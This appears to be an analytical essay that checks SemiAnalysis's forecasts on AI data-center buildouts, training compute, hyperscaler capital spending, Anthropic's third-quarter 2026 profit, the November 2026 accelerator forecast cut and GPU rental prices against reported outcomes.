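In March 2026, SemiAnalysis told clients to expect a delay at Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The campus was supposed to begin operating in late 2026 on power from its own two gas plants. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a stricter permit. The limits requested in the permit applications were 248.90 and 249.97 tons, but state regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

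Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the site had no pipeline. New Mexico had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast for the site's first power to 2029. Oracle told investors on June 10 that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

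Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, gives 2028 as the campus's completion date, with 1,750 MW for the computers alone. SemiAnalysis expects the campus to still have no power then, so at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. If the site has no power in July 2027, Oracle will have missed its date, but that alone won't show that SemiAnalysis's 2029 forecast is right.

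SemiAnalysis forecast that CoreWeave as a whole would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, which matched the company's guidance. CoreWeave will report the actual figure in early 2027. Even if the forecast is exactly right, it will only show that SemiAnalysis was as accurate as CoreWeave. Their agreement is still somewhat informative, because SemiAnalysis had just disagreed with the company about something else.

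### Colossus 2 and the first gigawatt

Colossus 2 is a data center in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. On September 16, 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called it the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World".

SemiAnalysis was very accurate about what had already been built. It counted 119 chillers in an August image and estimated 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that SpaceX later disclosed, in its filing to go public, a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s using about 210 MW. Epoch AI dates that cluster to October.

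The forecasts were less accurate. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI's capacity for a single training cluster to pass Meta's and Anthropic's by the third quarter of 2025, which had two weeks left when they made the forecast. Anthropic's main site was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of power for the computers alone, including those in its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

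| Date | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | 239 MW | 626 MW |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 946 MW | 1,037 MW |

On these figures, Colossus 2 passed New Carlisle about nine months late, and only for a few months. SemiAnalysis's claim is partly defensible because its wording could cover both of xAI's Memphis sites. Adding the 340 MW that Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives for the older site would have put xAI ahead in October 2025. But the headline was about one data center, so that reading doesn't apply to it.

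New Carlisle also reached a gigawatt first, in October 2026 if only the computers' power is counted. Epoch AI uses whole-site power for its own 1 GW milestone. With its usual allowances for cooling and other equipment (20% for Amazon, 40% for most others), New Carlisle would have had 1,092 MW in March 2026, and Colossus 2 would have had about 690 MW in April and 1,320 MW in June.

The satellite estimates are rough, however. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its figures for computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An undated Epoch AI listing gives Colossus 2 as 1,246 MW instead of 946 MW, which may reflect a different estimate or later growth. If the site was already that large before October 2026, it did win the race, at least by computer power. Epoch AI was also too optimistic about the site. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2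 would reach 1 GW in February 2026, but in January the site had enough cooling for only 350 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

xAI's gas turbines, by contrast, arrived about a year earlier than forecast. SemiAnalysis had passed on a supplier's expectation that xAI would have more than 1.1 GW of turbines running by the second quarter of 2027, including some at the older site. The data firm Cleanview estimates that the plant serving Colossus 2 already had about 1.3 GW of turbines by mid-May 2026. The data center still didn't get near a gigawatt until June, so turbines are a poor guide to when computers will run if the cooling isn't finished.

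### Will the world add 50 GW in 2027?

In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world would add 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027. They were answering the investor Brad Gerstner. By their account, he showed a SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW on the *All-In Podcast*, called it too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. They don't explain why their forecast differs from the 43 GW one. If both numbers measure the same thing, SemiAnalysis raised its forecast by 16% around the time it answered Gerstner's criticism.

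Its main evidence is 40 campuses in advanced construction that are due to deliver more than 24 GW in 2027. Most already have cooling and electrical equipment installed outside. Customers had also signed binding leases worth slightly under $1 trillion since January, though a lease commits the tenant to pay and doesn't guarantee that the developer will finish on time.

The 40 campuses are evidence against Gerstner's forecast of 25 GW. If they all open on schedule, the rest of the world needs to add only 1 GW to reach that total. If 30% of their capacity slips into 2028, they would deliver about 17 GW, and all other sites together would have to supply 8 GW for Gerstner to be right or 33 GW for SemiAnalysis to be right. SemiAnalysis says it is tracking several hundred other sites in advanced construction, so 8 GW looks too low. It is much harder to judge from outside whether the other sites can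 supply 33 GW.

Counting the capacity that opened between January and December 2027 would settle the disagreement, and a total above 37.5 GW would be closer to SemiAnalysis's forecast. But the two sides would first need to agree on what to count, because sites that draw 50 GW in total might hold only 38 GW of computers. Buildings with power may also not be full of working chips, and that gap could widen in 2027 if, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest, chips become scarcer than powered buildings. Epoch AI's public database could provide a partial check, but it leaves out many sites smaller than 100 MW.

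### From chips to training compute

AI forecasters often want to know how much computation went into a particular model. The usual calculation is

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × time

where utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that the training run achieves, and time is in seconds. Epoch AI estimates that the chips at Colossus 2 can together perform 2.2 × 10²¹ simple (8-bit) operations a second. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilization would give about 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations. No real run there is likely to be that large, since SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

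OpenAI has never published the inputs for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. In July of that year SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32–36% utilization. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, so the middle of those ranges gives

25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵

Epoch AI's widely used estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, agrees with SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI started from the same reported chip count, duration and utilization, so the agreement is not evidence that SemiAnalysis was right.

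The following month, SemiAnalysis predicted that Google, then preparing its Gemini models, would exceed GPT-4's training compute fivefold before the end of 2023. Google announced Gemini that December but did not disclose its compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2.4 times as many as GPT-4, which would make the forecast too high by a factor of about two. But the Gemini estimate relies on benchmark scores and guesses about hardware, and the GPT-4 estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. If GPT-4 took half as much compute as reported, the ratio would be 4.8 and the forecast nearly correct. The forecast was probably too high, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much.

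Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that OpenAI's training run at the time was more than ten times the size of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published a figure that would confirm or refute this.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many readers took this as the cost of building DeepSeek's AI. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

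The two sets of numbers are compatible. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers one final training run and, according to its report, excludes earlier research and experiments, while SemiAnalysis was estimating everything the company had. A fleet of 50,000 such chips could supply V3's chip-hours in 56 hours if training could spread across all of them efficiently, so the size of one run is weak evidence of the size of the fleet.

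SemiAnalysis was right that the $5.6 million figure left out most of the cost, but its estimate of 50,000 chips remains unconfirmed. In March 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it was using an average of about 1,800 H800s to serve its V3 and R1 models. That is far fewer, but it again covers only one use of DeepSeek's chips. Later articles that repeat the 50,000 figure on SemiAnalysis's authority add no new evidence, such as an inventory from DeepSeek or sales records from its suppliers.

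## Capital spending and the forecast cut of November 2026

SemiAnalysis can use counts of chips and buildings to estimate both capex and revenue. In outline, a buyer's capex is its spending on accelerators plus the cost of the buildings, networks and power equipment around them, and a cloud company's AI revenue is the gigawatts it has in service times the yearly rent for a gigawatt. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Patel put that rent at roughly $10 billion.

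Both calculations can be wrong even when the chip count is right. For instance, companies often spend the money in a different year from the one in which the capacity opens. The podcast's host pointed out that SemiAnalysis's forecast of $600 billion in hyperscaler capex for 2026 would rent almost 50 GW for a year, while the United States was adding only about 20 GW. Patel answered that much of the money was for later years, including construction for 2027 and deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. Some of the spending on capacity opening in 2026 had also been recorded in 2025.

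Forecasts of computing demand are also sensitive to assumed prices and margins. Patel estimated that Anthropic would add $60 billion of revenue over ten months, which would take $40 billion of computing, or 4 GW. That assumes a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of one third. By July, SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin was in the mid-60s in percentage terms, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*. At 65%, the same revenue would need only $21 billion of computing, or about 2 GW.

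Financing is even harder to forecast. A developer with land, permits and a half-finished building still has to borrow, and satellite images don't show when a lender is about to back out.

### Amazon's cloud growth

In September 2025 investors thought Amazon was losing the AI race. Its shares had done the worst of the four big technology companies that year, and SemiAnalysis had itself warned of a "cloud crisis" at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, two and a half years earlier. On September 3, *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) forecast that AWS's annual growth would pass 20% by the end of the year. Clients had received it a month before.

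The reasoning came from the data center model. Three AWS campuses for Anthropic, with more than 1.3 GW of power for the computers alone, were almost finished but generating little revenue. At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt a year, they would bring in about $3.3 billion a quarter once full, adding roughly 12 percentage points to AWS's growth. The Trainium chips in them probably rent for less, but the effect would still be large.

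AWS grew 20.2% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*. Amazon reported growth of 24% for the fourth quarter, 37% for the second quarter of 2026 and 39.3% for the third, the fastest rate in nearly five years.

The forecast was a clear success because it named a company and a date and went against market opinion at the time. The explanation is less certain. AWS growth first passed 20% in a quarter that had four weeks left when the article appeared, and the new campuses can't have contributed much by then. Growth was also already accelerating before the article. Wallstreetcn counts six consecutive quarters of acceleration to September 2026, which puts the start in the spring of 2025. Anthropic's campuses probably drove much of the later growth, but Amazon doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays.

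### Hyperscaler capex in 2026

The $600 billion forecast, which covered Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, was less daring than it sounds. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon had already announced in February that it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Patel cited $180 billion for Google. Together, these figures made up 63% of the total, leaving $220 billion for Microsoft and Meta. Wall Street analysts rely on the same company guidance, so matching or beating their consensus would be weak evidence of skill.

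Spending has since been higher. Amazon raised its plan to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October, after spending $75.9 billion in the third quarter. Its cash flow figures imply net capital spending of about $211 billion in the 12 months to September. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought more than $51 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter, an annual pace of over $200 billion.

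PBS reported that the four companies and Oracle together expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026. Unless Oracle accounts for at least $100 billion of that, SemiAnalysis's forecast was too low. If Oracle's share is $50 billion, the error is at least 8%. The companies will report their full-year totals in early 2027, but those totals will correspond only roughly to SemiAnalysis's chip counts. Amazon's capex, for example, includes warehouse robots and satellites.

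### Anthropic's third-quarter profit

On July 8, 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). It based the forecast on a model of the private company's accounts, built up from products, price tiers and types of customer. In November, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

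"Profit" can mean several things, and on one of them the title was right. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges, was 15%, or about $2.5 billion. But 许 reports that SemiAnalysis forecast $1 billion of earnings before interest and tax under standard US accounting rules, at a margin of about 6%. That is essentially operating profit, so the forecast was a miss. (Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion is the wrong comparison, because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

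The 6% margin also reveals roughly what revenue and costs SemiAnalysis expected:

| Third quarter of 2026 | SemiAnalysis, July | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $16.7 billion (implied) | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | about $15.7 billion (implied) | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit | $1.0 billion | −$0.567 billion |
| Operating margin | 6% | −3% |

The revenue forecast was about 2% low, which is excellent for a company whose sales grew 47% in a single quarter. The profit forecast was too optimistic because SemiAnalysis underestimated costs by about 10%. Percentage error is useless for profit here because the usual formula gives −276%, which makes the forecast look too low rather than too high.

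Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It spent $5 billion on short-notice capacity in the quarter, according to Sacra, and $9.86 billion on computing in total. Revenue was 1.72 times that total, down from 2.08 times in the previous quarter. If the ratio had stayed at 2.08, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on computing and made a profit of $1.1 billion.

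It also took $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those, the profit would have been $1.4 billion. Either item alone was large enough to make the forecast wrong. Nobody could reasonably expect a model of AI sales to predict the donations. It is fairer to criticize SemiAnalysis for underestimating the computing costs, because Patel had said months earlier that Anthropic had signed too few long contracts and would have to pay high prices for last-minute capacity.

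The forecast looked safe for a while. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic hits $16.8B revenue in Q3 and turns profitable before its IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors in mid-October that it had become profitable on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

### The cut of November 13

On November 13, SemiAnalysis released new accelerator forecasts, 11 days after the previous set. It left its forecast for 2026 accelerator spending almost unchanged at $392 billion and lowered its forecasts for every later year.

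| Year | Old forecast | New forecast | Cut | Growth in the new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about $774 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | about $1.05 trillion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

The new figures come from 456X Semi-AI and EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). 东方财富网's *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (2026) gives the old figure for 2030, and the other old figures are calculated from the size of the cuts. SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecast for the four years by $1.6 trillion, or about a third.

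For 2030, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for spending by more than its forecast for chips. It lowered the area of silicon in accelerators by 15% and the amount of HBM by 12%. Most of the cut in spending comes from lower prices. SemiAnalysis now expects Feynman, a future Nvidia chip, to sell for $98,000 instead of $110,000, and the chip after that for $118,000 instead of $191,000. It also expects cheaper HBM, which lowers the price of everything built with it. The exception is 2028, for which it cut HBM volume by 30%, slightly more than spending.

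The new forecast depends heavily on prices. Silicon area still grows 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows 21% and 5%, so spending per unit of silicon would have to fall by a third in each year. Part of the fall comes from a shift toward cheaper suppliers, since SemiAnalysis cut Nvidia's computing revenue for 2030 by 66% but left the volume of Broadcom's custom chips unchanged. Even so, two such falls in a row are a bold forecast for an industry that was still paying sharply higher prices for memory in September 2026.

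SemiAnalysis gave three reasons for the cut. The AI labs' revenue growth had slowed, investors and lenders had become more cautious, and the US midterm elections had delayed 5.8 GW of data centers that developers had planned to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It said the elections mattered less than the other two.

Arithmetic supports that ranking. The delays could explain the whole cut only if each delayed gigawatt held $276 billion of accelerators. In October, a SemiAnalysis analyst valued a recent long-term contract at about $100 billion per gigawatt, including the building. Delays also postpone chip purchases rather than cancel them.

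Revenue growth at the labs did slow. In July SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue, its current sales pace extended over a full year, at over $60 billion and expected it to rise by more than $10 billion a month in the second half of 2026. By late October it had reached about $80 billion, an increase of only about $5 billion a month.

SemiAnalysis says it is still more optimistic than consensus about lab revenue, but it cut the forecast partly because whether a project gets a loan depends on what others expect. Projects without a hyperscaler as tenant have suffered most, which hurts Nvidia in particular because it sells more to small cloud companies.

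### What changed in 11 days?

SemiAnalysis had sounded confident about construction for most of the autumn. Its *Sitemap* (2026) lists an article called *Everyone Says Datacenter Moratoriums Are Killing the US Buildout. We disagree*, and the forecast of 50 GW for 2027 followed in October. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* appeared the week before the midterms, with a subtitle that linked the vote to construction in 2028.

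SemiAnalysis could dismiss the moratoriums and still worry about the election without contradicting itself, because it argued on X that moratoriums often fail or expire, while laws last. But the political risk was publicly known before the vote. In August, Texas's governor signed a moratorium on new data centers and boasted of halting up to 1,800 projects, according to The Bulwark's *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers*. Brookings also warned that victories for opponents of data centers could slow construction.

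The charitable interpretation of the November cut is that SemiAnalysis responded quickly to new facts. It had published the earlier forecasts on November 2, the day before the US election. Anthropic's operating loss also became public on November 2, too late for the forecasts to reflect it. Many forecasters would have waited for the next quarterly update before cutting a headline number by 40%. SemiAnalysis also moved before much of Wall Street. On November 12, the research firm Bernstein put consensus capex for 2028 at about $1.6 trillion, using accelerator forecasts from before the election.

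The dates mostly support the unkind interpretation that the old numbers were never as solid as they looked. The election was the only clearly new event, and SemiAnalysis called it the least important reason for the cut. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been public since October 15. Its prospectus gave the second-quarter figure on October 26, so anyone could calculate that growth had fallen from 144% to 47%. Amazon's and Alphabet's shares had dropped at the end of October as investors worried about how much cash the companies were burning.

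On October 27, when most of this was known, SemiAnalysis staff discussed Anthropic's prospectus in upbeat terms, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. They praised the company's margins and thought it could easily afford its computing commitments. This doesn't contradict the later cut, since a company can have good margins while its growth slows, but they gave little sign that a cut was coming.

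A large model takes time to rework, so the November 2 release may have contained older assumptions. That would make it more outdated than overconfident, but a range might still have warned a client who bought on November 3. If an election might delay several gigawatts, an average forecast should also be lower before the vote, in proportion to the risk.

None of this shows which set of forecasts is better, because the figures for 2027 onward can't be checked until early 2028 at the earliest. If accelerator spending in 2027 exceeds about $700 billion, the forecast that SemiAnalysis abandoned will have been closer.

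Before US markets opened on Monday, November 16, Nvidia's shares were down 4.0%, TSMC's 5.3% and Micron's 5.8%, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. Huang had also just resigned from Nvidia (he returned later that month), so we can't tell how much of the fall SemiAnalysis caused. The falls don't fit the details of its forecast very well. TSMC fell more than Nvidia, although SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast for silicon, the source of TSMC's revenue, far less than its forecast for Nvidia's revenue.

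### A chip surplus?

On November 24 SemiAnalysis told clients that it was "starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown" for Nvidia chips. Its main example was SpaceX, which rents out accelerators on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour per chip to $10–12, about what its biggest customers already paid. It also reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, which SpaceX offered to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

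SemiAnalysis thought chip supply could exceed demand in the United States for two reasons. Google and Amazon will have more of their own chips to offer in 2027. A US export rule of November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so chips meant for that region may go to the United States instead. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) values the affected shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026. That is less than 3% of the year's accelerator spending, so redirected chips alone are unlikely to cause a glut. The overall growth in supply is much larger, with JPMorgan forecasting in June that AI chip shipments would rise 43% in 2027, to 23.3 million.

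GPU rents have fallen across the market, but from a high level. An index of actual rental deals compiled by the firm Ornn shows Nvidia's B300 down 24% since mid-October, and the H200 down 16% and the B200 down 9% since early November. The B200 still rents for 48% more than in late August, having lost less than a quarter of its autumn rise.

In March SemiAnalysis expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026. It has not exactly reversed that forecast, since it says demand for AI computing remains strong, but a surplus would prove the forecast wrong. Patel has put the full cost of an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. The H200 is the same processor with more memory, and even SpaceX's discounted rate of $5 an hour is more than three times that cost. In a real glut, owners with idle chips would undercut one another until rents were much closer to cost.
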